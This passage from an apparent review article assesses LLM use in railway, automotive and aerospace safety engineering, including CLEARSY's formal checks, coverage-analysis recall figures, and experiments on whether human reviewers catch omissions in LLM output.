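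The data may also be missing by mistake. The solver reads the simulator's database only after another program, which the team developed with Claude, has converted it. If this program dropped the loops, the loop rule would have nothing to check. Such cases get a separate result, which prompts an engineer to ask why. The solver's certificate doesn't cover the conversion, so after a conversion error the solver could give an exact answer about a track that differs from the one in the database.

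This safeguard works only when a rule finds nothing. A single pair of balises on the same edge is enough for the five-metre rule to report a pass, even if a closer pair lies across the boundary between two edges.

CLEARSY has also run three rules on what it calls a production database, and all three passed, but this was a demonstration scenario with three signals and six balises, far smaller than a real line. CLEARSY (2025) used the same solver with more than 260 checks in an independent second review of data for line 6 of the Paris metro, but the rules that Claude wrote haven't yet had a comparable test.

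### The scenario that the simulator refused

Claude also wrote a scenario for CLEARSY's ETCS simulator. The file was well formed, and the team's software could read it and write it out again without errors, but the simulator would not load it. CLEARSY presents this as its main example of a formal check stopping a plausible LLM mistake.

The simulator rejected Claude's scenario because it lacked the two fingerprints that every scenario needs, which are short codes that a separate program calculates from the data. The rejection isn't evidence that the simulator would stop dangerous track data. This check would not reject a scenario that had valid fingerprints but allowed 165 km/h through points built for 100 km/h.

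Engineers have to find such errors in their review. CLEARSY's plan lists eight kinds of material to review, and for each it names the reviewer, the document to compare against and the reasons for rejection. A rule can be rejected for demanding more or less than the clause it came from. *Pragmatic Uses of AI in Formal Methods-Based Railway Projects* (Lecomte, Almeida and Maury, 2026) gave a short overview of the company's AI work in May, before the progress report. The review results were still to come in July. CLEARSY promised a further paper with the numbers of accepted, rejected and reworked drafts and the time the reviewers spent, but none seems to have appeared by early December. There is therefore no known rate at which Claude misreads clauses, although an assessor would need this figure most.

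Results may also differ in real projects. The trial used Claude over the internet with only demonstration data, whereas customers' data would require an LLM on private computers, which CLEARSY expects to be weaker. CLEARSY argues that a weaker LLM would mainly add review work, because the solver catches wrong output from any LLM. That argument holds only for errors the solver can detect, which don't include misread clauses.

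### Matching tests to requirements at Alstom

Under rail standards, a company should also show which tests cover which requirements. Engineers record this in a table, and mistakes can survive the usual review by other engineers. In *LLM-based Coverage Analysis of Tests and Requirements*, Mariotti, Sarti and colleagues had an LLM judge the links instead. Their first project had 66 requirements and 34 tests, and for each of the 2,244 pairs the LLM judged whether the test covered the requirement fully, partly or not at all. The researchers compared its answers with the table that engineers had approved during the project.

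Over ten runs, the LLM missed an average of 112 of the 178 links in the approved table, or 63%. The paper reports that 91% of all answers were right and only about 5% were missed links, but most of the pairs it was tested on have no link. A program that answered "not covered" every time would be right for 92% of the pairs without finding any links.

Mariotti and colleagues set aside precision and recall because so many of the pairs are unrelated. That is actually a good reason to use them, since neither measure gives credit for recognising unrelated pairs. Their counts for five projects give the following picture:

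| Project | Pairs | Links in approved table | Found by the LLM | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,244 | 178 | 66 | 37% | 82 |
| 2 | 352 | 41 | 25 | 61% | 63 |
| 3 | 1,220 | 128 | 73 | 57% | 219 |
| 4 | 825 | 42 | 32 | 76% | 8 |
| 5 | 836 | 39 | 23 | 59% | 16 |

Recall varies from 37% to 76% across projects. The researchers still consider the results comparable, and the missed links do make up between 1% and 5% of all pairs.

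In the first project, a longer prompt with examples raised recall to about 60%, but it also increased false alarms from about 90 to 400 and running time from eight minutes to more than half an hour. An engineer would then have to go through about 500 proposed links to find the 107 that are in the approved table. Some of the false alarms may be real links that the engineers overlooked, but the study doesn't report anyone checking them.

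Which error is worse depends on how the company uses the tool. Mariotti and colleagues worry most about missed links, because a gap in the table can delay the discovery of a problem. An assessor might worry more about false alarms, because wrongly reporting that a test covers a requirement can make an untested requirement look tested.

The number of missed links in the first project stayed between 105 and 115 in all ten runs, which the researchers take as a sign of consistency. They don't report whether the LLM missed the same links each time. If it did, merging several runs wouldn't help, although merging did help with GPT-4's block lists. The LLM also saw only one requirement and one test at a time, so it couldn't judge whether three tests that each cover part of a requirement together cover all of it.

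### Finding what changed in a specification

Car suppliers regularly receive new versions of a customer's requirements and have to find out what changed. *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for this task from the University of Oldenburg and the German branch of DENSO, a car parts maker. In the first attempt, a single LLM call had to summarise a new section, find the matching old sections and list the changes. The LLM did not follow some instructions and produced made-up content, and small changes to the prompt had side effects. On long documents, it missed many changes. Larger LLMs did better but still had these problems.

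The team then split the work between conventional programs and an LLM. A program divides both documents into sections. For each new section, the LLM returns only the numbers of the corresponding old sections, and a program fetches their text. The LLM then compares the two texts, sometimes looking for a specific kind of change, such as "shall" becoming "may" or a different tolerance. For every change, it must quote the passages from both versions.

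DENSO's own documents are confidential, so the researchers tested the method on two versions of Automotive SPICE, a public standard for development processes with about 150 pages per version. Engineers checked the reference list of matching sections. Working section by section was clearly better at finding the matches than the single large prompt. Combining the answers of three LLMs raised recall to 0.79. A program then discarded matches whose wording was hardly more similar to the new section than the wording of randomly chosen sections, which raised precision to 0.87 but slightly lowered recall.

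These figures measure how well the LLMs found the matching sections in the old version. With a recall of 0.79, they missed about one in five. Suppose the old version required braking within 500 milliseconds and the new one requires it within 300. If the LLM misses the old passage, the requirement looks new, and engineers aren't told that the limit has become stricter. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of the actual changes the workflow found, which is what an engineer needs to know.

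Deleted sections are a particular risk because the workflow starts from the new version. The workflow considers a deleted section only if an LLM matches it to one of the remaining sections. A conventional program could list the old sections that weren't matched to any new section, but the paper doesn't describe such a check.

Once the changes are known, an LLM updates the design in SysML v2, a version of SysML that engineers can write as text. The researchers illustrate this with a simplified emergency braking system. The LLM makes one change at a time, and after each one a program compiles the model and checks for structural errors, such as two outputs connected to the same input. In one recurring failure, the model passed these checks, but the LLM then replaced "::" with "." when it wrote the final file, which no longer compiled. The workflow now keeps the last version that passed and uses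 it if the final file fails, but still reports the failure. Syntax errors seem to be common. In *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs*, between 40% and 80% of the SysML v2 models that two LLMs produced had correct syntax, depending on the LLM and the task.

A model that compiles may still implement the change wrongly, so the workflow also produces new tests. It links each variable in a changed requirement to a specific port, state or attribute in the model, then generates test inputs and a formal condition for the correct response. An engineer can trace each test back to the change that led to it. Cheng and colleagues don't report any test results, so it is unclear how many wrong updates the tests would catch. They say parts of the workflow are already in use and save a lot of time, but they give no figures.

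### Event chains checked for order and timing

The October 2026 workflow from the Technical University of Munich checks the order and timing of a car's actions for faults. An LLM reads the program code and writes an *event chain*, a sequence of steps such as "camera senses", "pedestrian detected" and "brake". A conventional program then checks the chain against rules such as "detect before brake" and "detect before 100". The second rule means that detection may take at most 100 milliseconds.

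The researchers tried this on three faulty programs. The first accelerates when it detects a pedestrian. The second brakes in response to a laser sensor, although the car has only a camera. The third brakes before it has detected anyone. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026), published in January, describes an earlier version of the test with ten runs per program. With GPT-5, the workflow identified the three faults in 90%, 90% and 100% of the runs. With Llama 3.3, which a company can run on its own computers, the rates were 70%, 80% and 80%. In October, two newer local LLMs reached 80% to 90%, and GPT-5 again reached up to 100%.

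Ten successes in ten runs give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%. All three programs were faulty, so the test doesn't show how often the workflow would reject a sound one.

None of the three faults concerns execution time, so these results are no evidence for the millisecond rules. The researchers also don't explain where the execution times come from. An LLM can't read them from the code, because they depend on the processor and on what else is running. Each time rule covers only one event. The emergency braking example has four steps, so if each may take 100 milliseconds, the car could need 400 milliseconds to react. At 50 km/h, it would travel more than five metres in that time.

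The order rules also have a gap. The rule for the first program requires any acceleration to come before the detection of a pedestrian, but Petrovic and colleagues don't define how it applies when the program never accelerates. If a missing event counts as meeting the rule, a program that neither accelerates nor brakes passes, even though the car ignores the pedestrian. If it counts as a violation, a program that brakes correctly and never accelerates fails. A further rule requiring braking within a set time after detection would be safer.

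Other parts of the Munich toolchain have clearer error rates. GPT-4o translated requirements into settings for a driving simulator. When related sensor requirements were grouped together, 80% of its first attempts were completely correct. When the researchers shuffled the same requirements, the share fell to 10%. For scenarios in which a car and a pedestrian had to meet at the right moment, none of its setups was fully correct, even with ten attempts. GPT-4o is an old LLM, but the effect of shuffling suggests that anyone testing a newer one should vary the order of the requirements.

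The researchers estimate that the toolchain makes development at least ten times faster, but they don't describe a comparison with engineers doing the same work without it. Such a comparison would have to include the time needed to review the toolchain's output.

### The nearest cases in aerospace

No published avionics case seems to be as detailed as CLEARSY's. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) deals with airborne software under DO-331, but it uses LLMs to write requirements and models instead of analysing existing ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Requirements Question Answering* tested five open LLMs on 6,696 questions, based partly on industrial aerospace software documents, and found their performance limited.

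At GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine parts, an LLM agent prepared load data for a structural analysis. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) reports that the agent correctly handled unexpected formats, units, names and methods in all ten runs. It left the engineering calculations to the company's verified tools. The work is related to certification, but it concerns metal parts, not software models.

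The avionics company Collins Aerospace has tested LLMs on a textbook example, the thermostat of an infant incubator. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM turn requirements into more than 40 *contracts*, formal statements of what a component may assume and must guarantee. Formal tools then checked the contracts and the code. At first, GPT-5.1 worked for 33 minutes without completing one block of contracts. After the team added reusable rules for writing contracts, GPT-5.2 completed all the tasks, though the newer LLM may explain some of the improvement. The team also kept the rules that led to contracts the tools accepted, but the tools can easily accept a contract that demands too little.

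The best error count comes from spacecraft software. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 79 requirements for software that turns a satellite towards the Sun when it has lost its orientation. Experts translated the requirements into temporal logic independently, then agreed on a reference version. They could translate 76 of them, and the other three were too general.

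GPT-4o translated 27 of the 76 correctly with a simple prompt. Ma and colleagues then gave it two aids: a dictionary that links technical terms to the software's variables, and sentence templates that force it to state the timing. A conventional program turned the completed templates into formulas. With these aids, 67 translations were correct. The tool also produced formulas for the three requirements that shouldn't have had any.

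One requirement is that the computer must switch to the star tracker immediately if the satellite navigation signal is missing for more than 12.8 seconds in a certain mode. The new tool wrote a formula that requires the switch at the same step as this condition is met. The kind of formula an older LLM-based tool produces requires only that the switch happen eventually, so a satellite that switches an hour later would satisfy it.

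Ma and colleagues then used an existing verification tool to check the software against the 67 correct formulas, and it confirmed 63 of them. They don't explain the other four. They left the nine wrong formulas out of this check, but they could identify those only because experts had already translated everything by hand. An engineer on a new project would have no reference version and would have to find the wrong formulas by reading all 79.

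## Whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

Most proposals for using LLMs in safety work end with a person checking the output. Marini and Krus (2026), in *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models*, call for "careful review" before LLM output enters an engineering design. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) recommends careful human oversight. CLEARSY's review plan is more specific than most, naming a reviewer and grounds for rejection for each kind of material, but it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers will find.

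Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which engineers review an LLM's analysis of a design model with known omissions. The closest evidence is an experiment on slices made without an LLM and another in which developers reviewed code with GPT-4's help.

### Accepting a false statement and failing to look

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. If an LLM's output places the integrator's limiter before the switch, an engineer may accept this without looking at the diagram. If the output omits the limiter, the engineer may never look at it.

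*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives an example of an error that a reviewer can catch. An LLM generates the claim that a car's automated braking is safe at night because of its infrared sensors. The engineer reviewing it knows that the car has no such sensors and rejects the claim. If the answer had been correct about darkness but had left out fog, it would have contained no false statement for the engineer to reject.

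Most research on automation bias comes from outside safety engineering. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, which traces the bias to how attention works rather than to carelessness. If that is right, telling reviewers to be careful may not help much. Siddique also suggests that reviewers are most likely to miss omissions because checking the items on a list is a limited task with visible progress, while the search for missing items has no clear end. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking what the LLM wrote, but nobody has measured this in safety work.

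Lucas Sanchez of the rail assessment body CERTIFER has a similar worry. In Critical Software's *Industry Voices*, he calls overconfidence in AI outputs the main risk AI brings to railway safety, and compares it to following a GPS down a closed road.

### Inspectors with and without slices

Briand, Falessi, Nejati and colleagues (2014), in *Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections*, tested whether people inspect a design better when they also have slices of it. The inspectors had to decide whether a SysML design met its safety requirements. According to Nejati (2015), in *Model-based design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing*, they were master's students working in a laboratory. The researchers had planted faults in the design's structure and behaviour. One group received only the full design, and the other also received the relevant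 slices.

The group with slices made more correct decisions, was uncertain less often and needed less effort. So a shorter diagram seems to help people find faults in a design that somebody else made, as assessors have to do.

However, these slices were more trustworthy than an LLM's. People first linked each safety requirement to the parts of the design that implement it, and an algorithm then extracted the slice from these links. Nejati, Sabetzadeh and colleagues describe the method in *A SysML-based approach to traceability management and design slicing*. In a case study on software that connects control modules to hardware, the team made 65 links for 30 requirements, and the modelling took about 40 hours. The slices left out 70% of the operations in the block diagrams and half the steps in the activity diagrams.

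The team proved that the algorithm is *sound*, meaning that any requirement that holds in the slice also holds in the full design. An LLM's list has no such guarantee. If it leaves out a faulty limiter, the slice can meet the reset requirement although the full model violates it. The team tested only the converse, that the slice contains enough to confirm every requirement the full design meets. A failure there is less dangerous, because it leaves the inspector uncertain, with a reason to look further.

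The benefit of a short diagram probably carries over to LLM slices that contain the fault. The experiment did not test what inspectors would do with slices that omit it. The students with slices could also still consult the full design, which an engineer who reads only the LLM's blocks would not do. A repeat of the experiment could add a group whose slices lack the faulty block. If that group found fewer faults than the group without slices, the slices would have drawn attention away from the fault.

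### Developers who started from GPT-4's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied what happens when reviewers start from an LLM's output. They planted 48 issues in small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, and had 29 developers with an average of 11 years' experience review the code. The programs were not safety-critical, and many of the issues concerned documentation or structure rather than wrong behaviour.

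The developers wrote 72 reviews. They wrote a third of them from scratch and another third starting from a review by GPT-4. For the remaining third, they started from a review in which the researchers had listed every planted issue. The researchers had ChatGPT rephrase this review and told the developers that it was generated automatically.

| Starting point | Planted issues already listed (average) | Planted issues in the final review (median) | All issues in the final review (average) | Different lines that received comments |
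|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 42% | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete review | 100% | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review found hardly any of the planted issues it had missed, and their final reviews included the same share of planted issues as those of developers who started from nothing. They mostly stayed near the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. One serious bug that GPT-4 missed was a hexadecimal conversion function that used base 8 instead of 16. The longer reviews contained more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, and the other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6.

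The experiment was too small to show that GPT-4's review makes no difference. The estimated odds of finding a planted issue were almost identical with and without the review, but the standard error implies a 95% range from about halving those odds to about doubling them.

Developers didn't save time either, even with the complete review, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This weakens the business case for LLM-assisted review, since checking the output properly may remove much of the expected saving.

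The study provides less evidence about false statements. Developers kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 issues that GPT-4 raised, but the researchers hadn't planted false ones, so this doesn't measure how often developers accepted false claims. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. In this eye-tracking experiment, participants reviewed code with planted faults, and some segments carried a label naming a fictional LLM tool as their author. Participants examined the labelled code as closely as the rest and spent more time on it. So people don't necessarily become careless when they are told that an LLM wrote something. But these faults were in the code on the screen, so the experiment doesn't test whether people notice omissions.

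For hazard analysis, Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Such studies count the errors experts corrected but not the ones they overlooked. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which consultants performed 19 percentage points worse with AI assistance on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

### The chance that both miss a defect

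An engineer who proposes a human check might argue that the LLM misses 10% of defects and a human misses 20%, so together they miss only 2%. This multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(LLM misses) × P(human misses, given that the LLM missed)

If an LLM misses 100 of 1,000 defects and a human reviewer searches for those as carefully as for any others, missing 20% of them, 20 defects remain, or 2% of the total. If the reviewer relies on the LLM's list and misses 80% of the defects it left out, 80 remain, or 8%.

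Even 8% is better than the 20% that the human would miss alone. Whether the combination beats an unaided human depends on how good the LLM is:

| | LLM misses | Human misses of those | Both miss | Human alone misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, independent errors | 10% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Illustration, reliance on the list | 10% | 80% | 8% | 20% |
| Siddique's assumptions | 35% | 91% | 32% | 15% |
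| Tufano and colleagues, rough estimate | 58% | 86% | 50% | 50% |

Siddique's row comes from a formula, not an experiment. The formula assumes that a reviewer who reads the LLM's analysis first keeps 80% of their ability because the LLM has narrowed their idea of what could go wrong. They keep 30% of that because most of their effort goes into checking, 70% of the remainder because they drop findings that the LLM doesn't support, and 60% of that because managers cut the schedule. Together, these factors leave about 10%, so a reviewer who would have found 85% of the issues alone finds only 9% of those the LLM missed. Siddique says that these values are illustrative. Because they largely determine the result, the formula shows only that human review could make an analysis worse.

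The paper also gives the wrong figure for the share of issues an LLM must find before a human reviewing its output does as well as a human working alone. It gives 74%, but its formula gives 84% under the same assumptions. The error matters if anyone uses the figure to set a limit, because with an LLM that found 74% of issues, the LLM and reviewer together would find 76%, well short of the 85% a human finds alone.

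For the last row, GPT-4 listed 42% of the planted issues on average and so missed 58%. The final reviews missed about 50%, which means developers also missed roughly 86% (50/58) of the issues GPT-4 had missed. This figure is rough because it mixes an average with a median and assumes that developers kept every planted issue GPT-4 had found. If the developers' errors had been independent of GPT-4's, 29% of the planted issues would have gone undetected.

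The figure may be as high as 86% because the developers searched less when they had a list, or because GPT-4 missed the issues that people also find difficult. Checking how often the unaided developers missed the same issues would separate these explanations. If they also missed 86% of them, the list did no harm. Tufano and colleagues published their data, so this check should be possible.

The formula also assumes that the human accepts everything the LLM got right. Thomas and Wagner warn of "unwarranted rejection" as well as over-reliance. In the illustration, if engineers wrongly dismiss 5% of the LLM's correct findings, they lose another 4.5% of all defects, which raises the total lost from 2% to 6.5%, or from 8% to 12.5%.

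### What an experiment would have to measure

To measure these numbers for design models, researchers need design models with known defects and a record of which defects the LLM found. They would then randomly assign engineers to review with or without the LLM's output, and record the result for each defect instead of one score per engineer. The unaided group's results on the defects that the LLM missed show how hard those defects are to find. If the other group finds fewer of them, the difference is the effect of seeing the LLM's output. Some of the design models should have no defects, because otherwise an engineer who objects to everything would score well.

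The experiment would have to be fairly large. To measure a reviewer miss rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points, researchers need roughly 60 independent observations of defects that the LLM missed. If the LLM misses one defect in ten, they need about 600 defects in total. They could save effort by selecting outputs with more omissions, but reviewers who keep finding gaps will probably become suspicious and search harder than they would at work.

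This problem gets worse as LLMs improve. An engineer who has checked 200 complete lists has little reason to search the whole diagram for the 201st. The combined result would still improve, because the engineer and the LLM together can't miss more than the LLM alone, as long as the engineer accepts its correct findings. But the engineer's check might then add almost nothing, and a safety argument that counts it as a second safeguard would be wrong.

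### Is checking easier than analysing?

The main reason to use LLM assistance is that people miss many problems without it. The unaided developers overlooked half of the planted issues, even though the programs were small and no employer had set a deadline. Engineers get tired and hurried, and Viger points out that they can overlook flaws in their own argument because of blind spots or confirmation bias.

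Viger's team tested an LLM with eight practitioners who were developing assurance cases. Both the LLM and the practitioners proposed defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the LLM and about 23% only from the practitioners. The practitioners added about a third of the LLM's suggestions to their assurance cases, and found the suggestions especially useful as a sanity check after their own first pass.

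According to Viger, this task is also relatively safe, because a false defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. At worst, engineers waste time on a problem that doesn't exist. This argument is convincing for individual defeaters, but a missing defeater can still create false confidence if engineers treat the list as complete. Viger acknowledges a similar danger when an LLM finds the parts of an assurance case that a design change affects, because it may leave out a critical one.

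The main objection to relying on human reviewers is that supervising an analysis is a different job from doing one, and, as Graydon and Lehman objected, nobody has shown that people are good at it. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes between people who produce good assurance cases despite struggling and people who produce good ones because they struggle. If engineers are in the second group, an LLM that writes the first draft removes the work through which they come to understand the system, so they may be less able to judge the draft.

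The two sides are partly describing different ways of using LLMs. Viger presents the LLM as support for engineers who still look for defeaters themselves, while Tufano and colleagues gave developers a finished review to start from. The results fit the idea that LLMs help most when they add to human analysis, but the studies used different tasks, and neither compared the two ways of using LLMs directly.

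### Analysing before seeing the output

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the LLM's comments only after they have submitted their own. The LLM's comments then can't influence the reviewers' own search and can only add to what they found. They didn't test this approach. It also saves no reading time, because the engineer still has to go through the whole model.

This order gives the best result in Siddique's formulas. The engineer and the LLM together find 90% of the issues, compared with 85% for an unaided engineer and 68% for an engineer who starts from the LLM's output. But the 90% figure depends on the engineer having the full time for the first analysis. Siddique says that time pressure applies to this phase too, but leaves it out of the formula. If time pressure reduced the engineer's ability by 15%, which Siddique considers typical when people and an LLM work separately,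 the result would be 81%, lower than for an unaided engineer. A company that adopts this order therefore has to give the engineer the full time for the first analysis.

In the same model, working separately and merging the results reaches 88% with three analysts, compared with 84% for a single analyst.

Analysing only a random sample this way takes less work. An engineer could search the whole diagram for 50 of 500 requirements, then compare the findings with the LLM's lists. The comparison also gives an estimate of how often the LLM leaves something out, though it misses anything the engineer also overlooked.

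### Planting known errors

A company can test how often its reviewers notice omissions by deliberately removing relevant blocks from some of the LLM's lists. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) uses planted defects to test LLMs as reviewers, and the same design would work with people. Each of its 30 documents contains five defects. The defect types include missing functionality, so the experiment can measure how often reviewers miss omissions as well as false statements.

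If a reviewer misses 8 of 20 planted omissions, the estimated miss rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%. Planted omissions may also be easier to notice than real ones. For example, any reviewer will notice if the only switch is missing from a list about switching. It is better to remove blocks that the LLM has left out of its lists for similar models. The company must also record every planted error and correct it afterwards, because any that stayed in the safety file would be a real error.

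Planting omissions can also keep reviewers alert, since they know that some lists are incomplete. However, a good score applies only to the conditions of the test. A reviewer who catches most planted omissions on an ordinary day may do worse just before a deadline.

### A reason for every block left out

The LLM could also be required to give a reason for leaving out each block, so that someone can check its omissions. For the integrator, it would list the ten blocks it selected and give a reason for excluding each of the other 47, such as "no path to yout" or "affects only the running total, which the switch ignores when reset is true". A conventional program can check the first reason by tracing the connections. The second depends on how the design behaves, so checking it takes a simulation, a proof or a careful reader.

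In a model with hundreds of blocks, this produces a long list of mostly trivial reasons, and reviewers may start to skim. Having a program remove the blocks with no path to the output would help, since reasons would then be needed only where a signal enters the slice from outside. The reviewer also has to watch for plausible but false reasons, because an LLM that overlooked a block's effect may well write that the block has none.

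This remedy works for block lists because the full list of blocks exists, but there is no full list of hazards to check against. Tetteh and colleagues' tool links each hazard to the losses it threatens, and each unsafe action to its hazard. When an LLM used the tool to analyse the tool itself, it listed losing these links as a hazard, because reviewers could then no longer detect gaps or unjustified items. Reviewers can use the links to find a listed loss that has no hazard attached, but not a loss that is missing from the list.

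### Matching the check to the risk

These remedies take time, so a company can't apply all of them to every use of an LLM. Simon Diemert and colleagues addressed this problem for assurance cases in *Balancing the risks and benefits of using large language models*, at the SAFECOMP safety conference in 2025. Viger, who works with Diemert, describes their proposal as a bow-tie framework for documenting and analysing the risks and benefits of each LLM use. Their position paper, *One-size-fits-all evaluation of LLMs for safety assurance considered harmful*, argues against a single evaluation for all such uses.

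Safety engineers draw a bow-tie diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They place safeguards on the lines that connect these to the event. For the integrator, the event could be the engineer relying on a list that omits the limiter. An unhelpful block name might cause it, and a program that traces connections could prevent it. The consequence might be a faulty limiter reaching the aircraft, unless later tests catch it. The diagram makes it easy to see when the only safeguard on a line is the engineer's review of the list.

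The same exercise for defeaters would probably lead to a lighter check, provided that the engineers also look for defeaters themselves. A false suggestion wastes some of their time, and a missing one leaves their own list unchanged. But if engineers skip 47 blocks because the LLM didn't mention them, the company needs evidence that reviewers notice omissions, or a check that doesn't depend on reviewers.

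An assessor can't tell from the finished analysis which arrangement the company used. Siddique points out that a failure table engineers worked out themselves can look identical to one drafted by the AI that they only edited. He therefore wants assessors to ask how people and AI divided each activity, whether the AI was good enough for that arrangement, and where each finding came from. A company could answer the first question with dated records of the list the engineer wrote before receiving the LLM's output.
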